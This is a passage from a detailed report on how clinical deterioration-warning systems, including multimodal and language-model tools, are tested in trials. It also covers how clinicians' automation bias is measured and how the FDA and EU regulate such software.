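Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected when staff took a culture and gave at least two doses of antibiotics, so septic patients whom nobody treated counted as free of sepsis. A live alert can also count as correct because a doctor who saw it ordered the culture and antibiotics that define the outcome. But if prompt treatment prevents a collapse, the alert that triggered the treatment counts as false.

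The team checked two of these possibilities. Sepsis rates did not change when the new version went live, so the alerts probably did not create many extra cases. The team then counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis). The AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, so the model does more than detect those orders.

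The choice of definition still favours the second version of Epic's sepsis model. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, that version trains on the same consensus definition that Wong and colleagues used in their evaluation. In a stricter test, clinicians would review a random sample of records without knowing the model's output.

### Silent trials and sample size

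A silent trial shows whether the data arrive in time, how often they are missing and how many alerts staff would get. Because nobody sees the alerts, they cannot change the orders used to define the outcome, but the trial also cannot show whether staff would respond to them.

Small silent trials give wide intervals. COMPOSER-LLM, the sepsis system that consults a language model, had a sensitivity of 70.8% among 139 septic patients in its live test. The 95% interval for a proportion p measured on n patients is approximately

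p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.708 and n = 139, this gives 0.708 ± 0.076, or about 63% to 78%, so the system might miss anywhere from 22% to 37% of cases. Narrowing the interval to five points either way would take about 320 septic patients, or roughly 9,000 encounters at Emory's sepsis rate. The same precision for the rarer events that NEWS2 predicts would take about 145,000 scores, at the Birmingham rate of 0.22% per daily score.

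Tests should report sensitivity separately for each patient subgroup. If a tenth of the 139 patients had dark skin and the sensitivity among them was also about 71%, the 95% confidence interval for those 14 patients would run from 47% to 95%. A trial of that size could not detect harm from biased oxygen readings in this group.

### Live use with outcomes measured

Live use can show whether care changes, but the comparison group is often poor. A model for delirium at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York is a good example because it combines several modalities, though it does not use a language model. Friedman, Parchure and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification*, describe how it works:

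1. One classifier turns words in the past 12 hours of doctors' and nurses' notes into a risk score.
2. A second classifier combines that score with vital signs, blood tests and ECG measurements.
3. Every day, the patient list marks people aged 60 or over as high or low risk.
4. A specialist team uses the list to decide whom to test first with the Confusion Assessment Method, a structured bedside assessment.

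On 19,615 live admissions, the model had an AUROC of 0.94, a sensitivity of 83%, a specificity of 90% and a PPV of 19%. The share of bedside tests that were positive rose from a monthly median of 4.4% before any such model to 17.2% with this one. Friedman and colleagues call this a fourfold increase in the detection rate.

Testing only high-risk patients would raise that rate even if the team found fewer cases. If 50 of 1,000 patients are delirious, testing everyone gives a rate of 5%. Testing only the 300 at highest risk, 45 of whom are delirious, gives 15% but misses five people. The raw counts are better evidence. The team diagnosed delirium in 184 admissions in the 13 months from March 2018 and 519 in the 13 months from March 2023, despite testing fewer admissions in the second period. But the periods are four years apart, and each patient had only one test in the earlier one.

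The accuracy figures also seem to count the roughly 16,600 untested patients as free of delirium. Together, the figures imply about 540 delirious patients among the 19,615 admissions, close to the 519 whom staff found among the 3,031 they tested. A delirious patient whom the model rated low risk would rarely be tested and would count as a correct "no", so the true sensitivity may be well below 83%. Testing a random sample of low-risk patients would measure it.

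This design also cannot measure the effect on patients. Those tested in the later period stayed a median of 13.1 days, compared with 6.8 before, almost certainly because the model selected sicker people. The same selection weakens the evidence for the reported fall in daily sedative doses.

The hospital group then ran the model at a second hospital, Mount Sinai Morningside, without retraining it. *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (Yesil, 2026) reports an AUROC of 0.91 on 9,020 admissions, a PPV of 25.9%, and a detection rate that rose from 9.2% to 19.6%. The result is encouraging because patients at Morningside were older and had different diagnoses. By comparison, *Artificial Intelligence in Delirium Care* describes an intensive care model whose AUROC fell from about 0.85 to between 0.74 and 0.78 on outside data. But both Mount Sinai hospitals belong to one group, and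 the detection rate has the same flaw as before. The study did not show shorter stays or fewer complications.

A system's effect on deaths is also hard to measure in live use. In 2022 Adams and colleagues reported on TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University that had monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. They studied 6,877 septic patients whom it had flagged before anyone gave antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower than when nobody did, after adjustment for how ill the patients were. The study compared fast responses with slow ones, not hospitals with and without TREWS. Clinicians may confirm alerts faster when the sepsis is obvious, and understaffing could both delay the response and worsen the rest of the patient's care.

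Another approach is to have the system contact the rapid response team automatically, so that staff don't have to decide whether to call. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, summarises Nahass and colleagues' evaluation of such a system. The team responded more often and fewer inpatients died, though this association could also reflect other changes in care.

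### Randomised trials

Random assignment tends to balance such differences, known or not. The most striking result comes from CONCERN, a classifier built on nurses' records. It updates a patient's risk score every hour, using patterns such as when and how often nurses assess the patient. Nurses check more often on patients who worry them, sometimes before any vital sign changes.

Researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems to use the CONCERN score or continue as usual. They randomised units instead of patients because staff cannot easily treat neighbouring patients on one ward under different systems. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in hospital with CONCERN and 0.95% without it, or one death avoided for every 250 patients. The adjusted reduction in the risk of death was 35.6%, according to *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers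 risk of death by 35%* in Becker's Hospital Review.

Assigning whole units weakens the statistics, because patients on one ward share staff and habits. The number of patients needed rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average number of patients per unit and ρ measures how alike they are. CONCERN's 60,893 encounters give an m of about 823. If ρ were only 0.001, the factor would be 1.8, and the trial would carry the information of about 33,000 independently assigned patients.

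Two other results of the CONCERN trial need careful interpretation. The first reports gave an 11.2% shorter stay, but *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) says a later correction reduced this to about 4%. Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports that transfers to intensive care were about 25% more likely with CONCERN. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, had listed unanticipated transfers among the bad outcomes it aimed to reduce. More transfers alongside fewer deaths may well mean that patients were rescued earlier, but this explanation was offered only after the result was known.

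CONCERN also complicates the warning about labels and clinicians' decisions. A model that detects staff concern adds little if it alerts the person who is already concerned, but it can be valuable if it alerts a doctor who can act on a nurse's unspoken worry.

Other trials are less encouraging. Yin and colleagues reviewed 28 randomised trials of surveillance outside intensive care and kept CONCERN out of their main analysis because it also included intensive care units. Six trials contributed to the estimates for death:

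| System, compared with usual care | Odds ratio for death | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules or scores | 0.91 | 0.35–2.30 |
| Predictive models | 1.22 | 0.61–2.31 |
| Continuous monitoring | 0.70 | 0.36–1.29 |

Every confidence interval is compatible with both substantial benefit and substantial harm, and the reviewers rate their confidence in the evidence as very low. Few trials were large enough. The analysis of deaths in the trials of continuous monitoring included 927 patients, about a ninth of the 8,262 needed to detect a one-fifth reduction in deaths.

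Staff can also undo random assignment. In the CoMET trial, some beds displayed a risk score and others did not. Clinicians tended to move patients they thought sicker into the beds with the display, which would make the display look harmful.

None of the classes in the review is a language model. The closest evidence comes from primary care. In 2025 Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to Penda Health clinics in Nairobi, where only some clinicians had a language model checking their records. Independent physicians judged that clinicians with the model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports of how they felt afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups.

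### What language models add to the work

A language model's summary is harder to test than a classifier's single output because it may contain ten statements, any of which can be wrong, and may leave out something important. Clinicians have to check each summary against the source data, and dangerous errors may be too rare to appear in a small sample. If clinicians find none in n summaries, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, since a rate that high would produce n clean summaries about 5% of the time. After 300 summaries with no dangerous errors, one in 100 could still contain one. At that rate, a 20-bed unit that produces an hourly summary for each patient would have almost five dangerous summaries a day.

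The wording of the prompt is part of the system, so testers should try several wordings with the same meaning and run each more than once. Developers should choose the final wording before the test begins, using cases that are not in the test.

Suppliers can also change the model itself. The Gemini fall detector's sensitivity dropped from 80% to 69% after such a change, and a hospital would not have known without repeating the test. Reliably detecting a drop of that size takes about 240 cases per version if each version is tested on different cases, and usually fewer if both are tested on the same ones.

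The hospital can insist on a fixed version of the model or run an open model on its own computers. It should keep a private set of test cases and repeat a short silent trial before any update goes live. Updates are harder to handle in a randomised trial, because the supplier may replace its model before the trial ends. CONCERN's trial, for example, took a year. Researchers would have to keep the same version for the whole trial or test the system together with its rules for updates.

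### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Three checklists cover different stages. They improve what researchers disclose, but a poor system can satisfy all of them.

- **TRIPOD-LLM** (2025) covers studies that develop or evaluate language models in health care. Its 19 main items ask for details such as the exact model and version, how the researchers designed the prompts, and who judged the outputs and how.
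- **DECIDE-AI** (2022) covers small, early tests in live care. It asks who used the system, how it fitted into their work, which errors and harms occurred, and whether anyone changed the system during the study.
- **CONSORT-AI** (2020) adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials. They include the version, the handling of missing or poor-quality inputs, how staff used the output, and an analysis of errors.

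### A minimum test plan for four modalities

For a system that uses vital signs, video, sound and text to warn of deterioration, a reasonable minimum would be:

1. **Fix the question in advance.** Write down the event, the warning time, who responds, the alert threshold and the result that would end the project. Use at least one outcome that no clinician's order defines, such as death or cardiac arrest.
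2. **Test on recent, unpublished records.** Keep each patient entirely in the training or the test set. Compare the system with NEWS2 and with the best model that uses a single modality.
3. **Measure what each modality adds.** Each of the following tests takes four runs, one per modality, on the same patients as the full system.

| Change to one modality | What the result shows |
|---|---|
| Retrain the system without it | Whether the sensor is worth installing |
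| Remove it only when the system makes predictions | What happens when the sensor fails |
| Replace it with another patient's | Whether the output depends on it |

A hospital that cannot retrain a supplier's model can still run the last two tests and compare the system with a separate model that never had the input. The differences may be small, so they need confidence intervals. Peng and colleagues calculate theirs by resampling whole patients, because readings from the same patient are not independent.

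4. **Repeat the test at a second hospital** outside the group, with the same threshold and at least 300 events, first without retraining.
5. **Run a silent trial.** Record delays, missing inputs and alerts per nurse per shift. Have clinicians check a random sample of the text, including summaries for patients who triggered no alert.
6. **Start live use on a few wards**, and record how staff respond, what they ignore and any harm.
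7. **Randomise wards**, with deaths and cardiac arrests as the main outcomes. Report transfers to intensive care without assuming that fewer are better.
8. **Keep testing after release.** Each month, measure PPV, calibration and the events that the system missed, separately for each patient group. Repeat steps 3 and 5 whenever the model, the prompt or a sensor changes, and return to the last approved version if the results get worse.

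## Do clinicians catch its mistakes?

Whether a system's error reaches a patient depends on the clinician who reads the output. Human review is the safeguard that hospitals and professional bodies mention most often. According to HIT Consultant, the American Nurses Association's 2026 report on AI keeps nurses as the final accountable decision-makers but also lists automation bias as a primary risk to patients.

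Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when one's own judgement or the evidence contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides it into errors of commission and omission. A doctor makes a commission error by stopping a drug because a summary misstates a blood result, while a nurse makes an omission error by doing nothing about a patient turning grey because no alert has sounded. Clinicians can also dismiss correct advice, as staff with alarm fatigue do. Human review works only if clinicians avoid both over-trust and under-trust, so studies need to measure both.

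### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from summer 2025. The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations.

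Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with altered advice. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the gap in reasoning scores on the altered ones was twice as large, about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the wrong advice was probably even larger.

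The Pakistani trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from following bad advice. Other evidence suggests that bad advice itself does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy below the level without AI. In the Pakistani trial, 20 hours of training did not prevent the problem, but there was no untrained group to show whether training reduced it.

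Experience more clearly helps clinicians catch mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right suggestions | Correct ratings with wrong suggestions |
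|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports a similar pattern for written breast-imaging cases, where residents at the higher training level showed much less automation bias (odds ratio 0.09). The study included only 20 residents, so the size of that effect is very uncertain. Ward staff at night are often the least experienced, which is a reason not to test these systems only on senior doctors.

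### The effect depends on how often the advice is wrong

In most studies the model's advice is usually right, and clinicians' average accuracy improves. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

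The study separates the two behaviours that matter. When the physician was wrong and the model right, the physician switched to the model's answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the model wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. The change in accuracy is approximately

P(physician wrong, model right) × a − P(physician right, model wrong) × (1 − s)

where *a* is the first of those rates and *s* the second. There were 171 decisions of the first kind and 48 of the second among 736, which gives 14.9 − 2.3 = 12.6 points, close to the 11.8 observed.

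If the same physicians, with the same habits, used a model that was wrong half the time, as in the Pakistani trial, and its errors were independent of theirs, they would gain 0.292 × 0.5 × 0.643 = 9.4 points and lose 0.708 × 0.5 × 0.354 = 12.5, so accuracy would fall by about 3 points. They would break even at a model error rate of about 43%. By contrast, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the model's displayed prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations. In 0.6% of observations, pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI advice.

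Most deterioration alerts are false, so they are far beyond that break-even point. But a false alert usually leads to an unnecessary bedside visit rather than a wrong diagnosis, and staff with alarm fatigue discount it. A generated summary that is right 95% of the time encourages staff to trust it, so they could end up ignoring a system's alerts while trusting its explanations too much.

Studies that use written cases may also exaggerate how readily doctors copy AI output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where a chatbot gathered information before the consultation. A program could barely distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who did not (F1 score 0.57). This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but it does not show that the doctors caught errors, since the notes would also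 look alike if doctors had ignored the chatbot or if its output had matched their own judgement.

### Why a fused output is harder to check

A threshold alarm concerns one reading, so a nurse can check it by measuring again. A multimodal system might instead report that a patient is probably developing heart failure because the ECG has changed since morning, the patient moved less overnight and the notes mention swollen ankles. To check this, a clinician has to find and compare both ECGs, review hours of video and reread the notes. Checking for omissions means going through everything. If checking took three minutes per summary, a 20-bed unit with hourly summaries would need one person to check them continuously.

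People tend to skip checks that are this laborious. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer more to an AI output the harder it is to verify. Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, observed something similar among 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward. The room had a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a screen showing scripted advice on drug doses for sepsis, supposedly from an AI. Each physician assessed six patients, and the advice was unsafe for two of them.

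The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92% for the unsafe ones because it also counts cases in which they asked for a senior opinion. Eye-tracking glasses, which worked for 19 physicians, recorded 37% more fixations on the recommendation when it was unsafe, but no more on the explanations, the monitor or the chart. The physicians had already examined the patient, so they may have had no need to look back. The unsafe doses were extreme, and a doctor can recognise an extreme dose without rechecking anything, but there is no such clue to a misread QRS complex in a fluent paragraph.

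### Do written explanations help or only raise trust?

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image.

| Output | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over working alone | Followed the model when diagnosis and explanation were both wrong |
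|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification | 65% (first choice) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians spot errors. The last column supports this only in comparison with the list of diagnoses, because radiologists followed wrong advice just as often with step-by-step reasoning as with almost no explanation. The model was wrong in only four to seven of the 20 cases, depending on the format. Some of the gain from step-by-step reasoning probably came from better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate in that format. The gain remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct, but it was no longer significant when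 they kept only cases in which the model was right in every format or wrong in every format.

Radiologists also followed a correct diagnosis 94.0% of the time when its step-by-step explanation was wrong, slightly more often than when the explanation was right (90.8%). They may have reached the same diagnosis themselves. Even so, the result is worrying for ECG models that often give the right diagnosis but cite findings they have not located.

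Sources have a similar double effect. Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians to rate whether each cited source supported the model's answer, and then compared their decisions:

| Behaviour | At least one source seemed to support the answer | None did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the model's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

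The second row is based on 48 decisions, and the sources were not randomly assigned. Physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support in them. Still, the model was right on 92.9% of questions when most raters found a supporting source and on 65.8% when they did not. Checking the sources therefore helps on average, but gives little protection against a wrong answer with a convincing reference.

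Other experiments had similar results, and *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two of them. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. In work by Umerenkov and colleagues, explanations raised physicians' agreement with the diagnoses they were shown.

### What nurses report

Most of these experiments involve doctors with time to think about one case. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), a report from the AI Now Institute, describes work on the ward from the nurses' side. It opens with the day of a fictional nurse, Susan, based on the experiences of real nurses. While she is with one patient, a remote "virtual nurse", whose name and location she never learns, interrupts to send her to another at risk of falling. Later she checks AI-written chart summaries and orders for errors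 and suggests corrections. She has also spent the week failing to find anyone who can override the scheduling software that put her on the shift.

A remote alert can go unchecked even with people involved, because the remote nurse watching the screen and the bedside nurse with the patient may each assume that the other has verified it.

This is an advocacy report, and AI Now Institute's *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio* calls the research programme behind it "action-oriented". It draws on eight focus groups with 16 registered nurses and a workshop with about 60, according to 格隆汇's Chinese news brief *研究：部分工会护士反映医院AI工具可能在“帮倒忙”* (2026). All belonged to one union, National Nurses United, and Wells and Park acknowledge that the sample cannot show how common these experiences are. HCA Healthcare, which uses the scheduling software in more than 130 hospitals, replied that the software's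 performance cannot be judged from the views of 16 union members and that it has saved nurse managers a lot of time.

The complaint about overrides concerns scheduling, but the same union also asked about clinical scores in a 2024 survey of more than 2,300 registered nurses and union members (*Nurses call for pause on healthcare AI*, Becker's Hospital Review). In facilities that use automated predictions of patients' outcomes and risks, 40% of nurses said they could not change the scores to reflect their own judgement (Advisory Board, 2024). Nurses cannot edit a NEWS2 total either, but the rules let their concern override it. The important question is whether nurses can act against a score without penalty, and the union has campaigned to protect those who do from discipline (Euronews, 2025).

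There is also evidence of benefit. McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI* reports that Mercy Health, a US hospital group, cut the time nurses spend on end-of-shift notes by 83% with a generative AI tool. But McKinsey is a consultancy that promotes such projects, and a reduction in writing time doesn't show how many errors the next shift has to find. The trial of CONCERN, the classifier built on nurses' records, is much stronger evidence, since deaths were lower on the units that used it. Rossetti (2026), a named inventor on a patent application for the technology, links that result to earlier escalation of care. The result is compatible with the AI Now report, because CONCERN passes nurses' own concern on to others, whereas the tools in that report mostly direct nurses' work or add to it.

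### Designs that make checking possible

**Systems could show the evidence behind each claim.** For example, a statement that the QRS complex has widened could appear beside the ten-second strip that shows it, with the measurement marked and the morning's strip underneath, so that a doctor could check it in seconds. A measurement program should choose the strip, because ECG-specific language models performed close to chance when asked where a finding was. The closest tests of this design, which used the source-linked answers and visual explanations described above, suggest that evidence that looks supportive also makes wrong claims more convincing. The earlier strip is therefore important because it could contradict the claim.

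**The system should give the alert before the recommendation.** It first reports that a patient's breathing rate has risen since 14:00, and the nurse or doctor records an assessment before opening the suggested cause and treatment. This preserves an independent opinion but may make the suggestion less useful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved accuracy when they came before doctors had formed a hypothesis and hardly helped afterwards. In a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, both orders improved diagnosis over conventional resources. Neither order has a clear advantage yet, and diagnosing a written case differs from responding to an alert.

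Warning physicians about doubtful answers may help them catch mistakes. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of them deliberately wrong. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating averaged from three language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the others (1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effects of the two cues. Other models may also detect inserted errors more easily than natural ones, and a green rating on an error that all the models share could make physicians more likely to accept it.

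Software can log each alert that staff dismiss, the reason they give and what happened to the patient. A hospital could then see which dismissals were mistakes. An acceptance rate of nearly 100% would also be a warning, since no current system is accurate enough to justify it. Nurses will record honest reasons only if managers do not use the log to discipline them.

**Alerts per shift should be limited.** At the rate that Pankhurst and colleagues measured in Birmingham, NEWS2 would raise about four alerts per 12-hour shift on a 20-bed ward. A cap would protect clinicians' attention, but more events would be missed. It should apply to predictions and never to alarms for readings that are already dangerous. None of the experiments above tested a cap or an override log. A trial could test both by randomising wards and measuring response times and missed events.

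## Which rules apply, and who is responsible for an error?

Hospitals can introduce alert caps and override logs on their own, but whether a regulator examines a system before it reaches a ward depends first on whether the law classifies it as a medical device.

### When is decision support a medical device in the United States?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses, treats or prevents disease as a medical device. In 2016, Congress exempted some decision support software. The FDA explains its reading of the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which is guidance and not binding law. Software is exempt only if its intended purpose meets all four conditions:

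1. Signal condition: it does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system, such as ECG leads and their electronics.
2. Information condition: it displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. Recommendation condition: it supports health care professionals, or gives them recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
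4. Review condition: it lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The signal condition matters most for multimodal systems, because a product that fails it is a device even if a doctor checks every output. The FDA describes a pattern as a series of repeated measurements. An ECG waveform is a pattern, so even software that only measures heart rate from it fails the condition. Software that diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of a cough also fails. Images that weren't taken for a medical purpose still count as medical images if software analyses them for one, so ward video would probably count.

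A single blood pressure result, by contrast, is medical information. The FDA acknowledges a continuum between one reading and continuous sampling, and its examples show roughly where readings become a pattern. Hourly pulse and oxygen readings from a patient's record are a pattern. Daily readings from a wearable device apparently are not. The FDA classes a program that uses them to predict heart failure admissions as a device, but does not list the signal condition among its reasons. Nurses in Birmingham took observations about every five hours, which lies between these examples. Software that uses only the latest set would probably meet the signal condition, but a classifier that uses trends over 12 hours, like the one in Wigan, might not.

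### Three versions of one product

Suppose a company sells three versions of software for patients whose condition is worsening. The FDA applies the conditions to each function separately, so which rules apply to each version depends on what it does as well as on its inputs.

| Version | Signal condition | Lists possible causes, with time to consider them | Sends an urgent alert |
|---|---|---|---|
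| Reads only notes | Met | Probably exempt | Device |
| Reads charted vital signs | Met for occasional readings, not for hourly ones | Probably exempt if readings are occasional | Device |
| Reads the raw ECG and video | Not met | Device | Device |

The last column is the same for all three versions because the FDA treats software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition such as sepsis and alerts staff, whatever its inputs. Such an alert fails the recommendation condition because it is a specific diagnostic output. It also fails the review condition because a clinician who has to act at once is unlikely to have time to check the basis for the alert. The FDA cites automation bias, which it says grows under time pressure, as a reason for this rule. The notes-only version therefore becomes a device if it issues such an alert instead of a summary.

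The "probably exempt" entries depend on the review condition, which is hard to meet. The FDA recommends that the maker identify the inputs, describe the development data and validation results in plain language, and point out missing or corrupted data for each patient. The FDA's examples do not cover language models, whose written reasons may not be the real basis for their recommendations.

The design of a hybrid system can also change its legal status. If an FDA-cleared program analyses the ECG and a language model receives only the resulting report, the language model may meet the signal condition, because the FDA generally counts the results of a properly used device as medical information. This helps only with non-urgent tasks, so software that uses ECG reports and blood results to spot a possible heart attack is still a device.

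Software that gives a single recommendation normally fails the recommendation condition, which covers lists of options. Since January 2026, however, the FDA has not intended to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, software may recommend one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. The FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate", according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper (2026) adds that the FDA can withdraw this leniency for a product or a whole category.

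The leniency does not extend to deterioration alerts. It covers software that estimates the risk of future heart disease from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test, but not if the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. It also excludes software that predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements to guide immediate escalation.

### How updates get approved, and whether any language model has been

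Most AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Of the 86 AI devices the FDA authorised in the second quarter of 2026, 84 took this route, according to Innolitics' *Q2 2026 AI/ML FDA Clearances and De Novos* (2026). CLEW Medical's AI predictor is a precedent for deterioration alerts. The FDA cleared it in 2021 and a second generation in 2024, HIT Consultant reported.

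A maker normally needs a new FDA submission for a device change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, but not for changes within a predetermined change control plan. In this plan, the maker describes future changes and the tests each must pass, and the FDA reviews the plan together with the device. Twelve of the 86 records from that quarter mention such a plan.

The plan for UpDoc, software that helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin, shows how strict the tests can be. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists six kinds of permitted change, including new languages, new insulin products and new ways of importing glucose readings. Every change must pass all automated tests. Imported readings must match manually entered ones exactly, and the dosing logic must remain deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same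 dose. The company must also keep a record linking each change to its reason and tests.

Such a plan would be harder to write for a system built on another company's language model, because the model's answers vary and the supplier may replace it. A workable plan would probably fix the model version and set a minimum level of performance instead of requiring identical answers.

UpDoc is also the subject of a dispute over whether the FDA has authorised any device built on a language model. In June 2026, the company announced clearance of what it called the first medical software with patient-facing language models, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. But a US health department spokesperson later told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with AI and none with generative AI. The FDA's summary of UpDoc describes a "conversation service" but never mentions a language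 model, and the software calculates doses by rules that a clinician sets. Most likely, the FDA cleared the dosing function and did not evaluate a language model as such.

The FDA has cleared products built on foundation models when their output is fixed. In September 2026, it cleared DeepHealth's program for marking suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays (Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026)). Software that writes radiology reports has so far received only breakthrough designation, most recently in November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026)). This designation speeds up the FDA's review but does not permit sale.

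Some patients may receive treatment from generative AI without any such review. In a pilot called TEMPO, the FDA allows selected companies to treat people with chronic conditions without prior authorisation while the companies collect data. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through an AI voice agent.

### What the FDA is considering

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It proposes judging risk on two scales: how far the software directs or takes action, and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. A deterioration alert would rank high for consequences even if a nurse decides what to do.

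*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the FDA bases its testing approach on the training of doctors. A maker would first run the finished product on standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, then confirm the result with patients' data, for example in a silent trial. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz notes that the agency has suggested this trade before but has been reluctant to make it.

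Under the FDA's proposal, the device maker would have to evaluate the finished device even if another company supplies the language model. The supplier could voluntarily file confidential information about the model with the FDA, and the device maker could then cite that filing (Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026)). The FDA also asked how device makers could detect and respond to a supplier's model updates, for example through contracts or technical controls.

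None of this is policy yet. The FDA states that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and does not settle whether the agency has the legal authority to carry out these ideas. Some lawyers question the agency's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. Patients, health care providers and companies submitted hundreds of comments (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*). Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

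### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU has no exemption like the American one. In 2017, its Court of Justice ruled that a program that checks a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device. All three versions of the invented product would therefore probably be devices if they gave advice about individual patients.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation classifies decision software by the harm a wrong decision could cause. If the decision could lead to serious deterioration or death, the software belongs in one of the two highest classes, and an independent organisation called a notified body has to assess it. The EU's AI Act treats a medical device with AI as high-risk if it needs such an outside assessment, and the maker then has to meet both sets of rules. The AI Act adds duties on training data, automatic logs and human oversight, including measures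 that help staff remain aware of automation bias.

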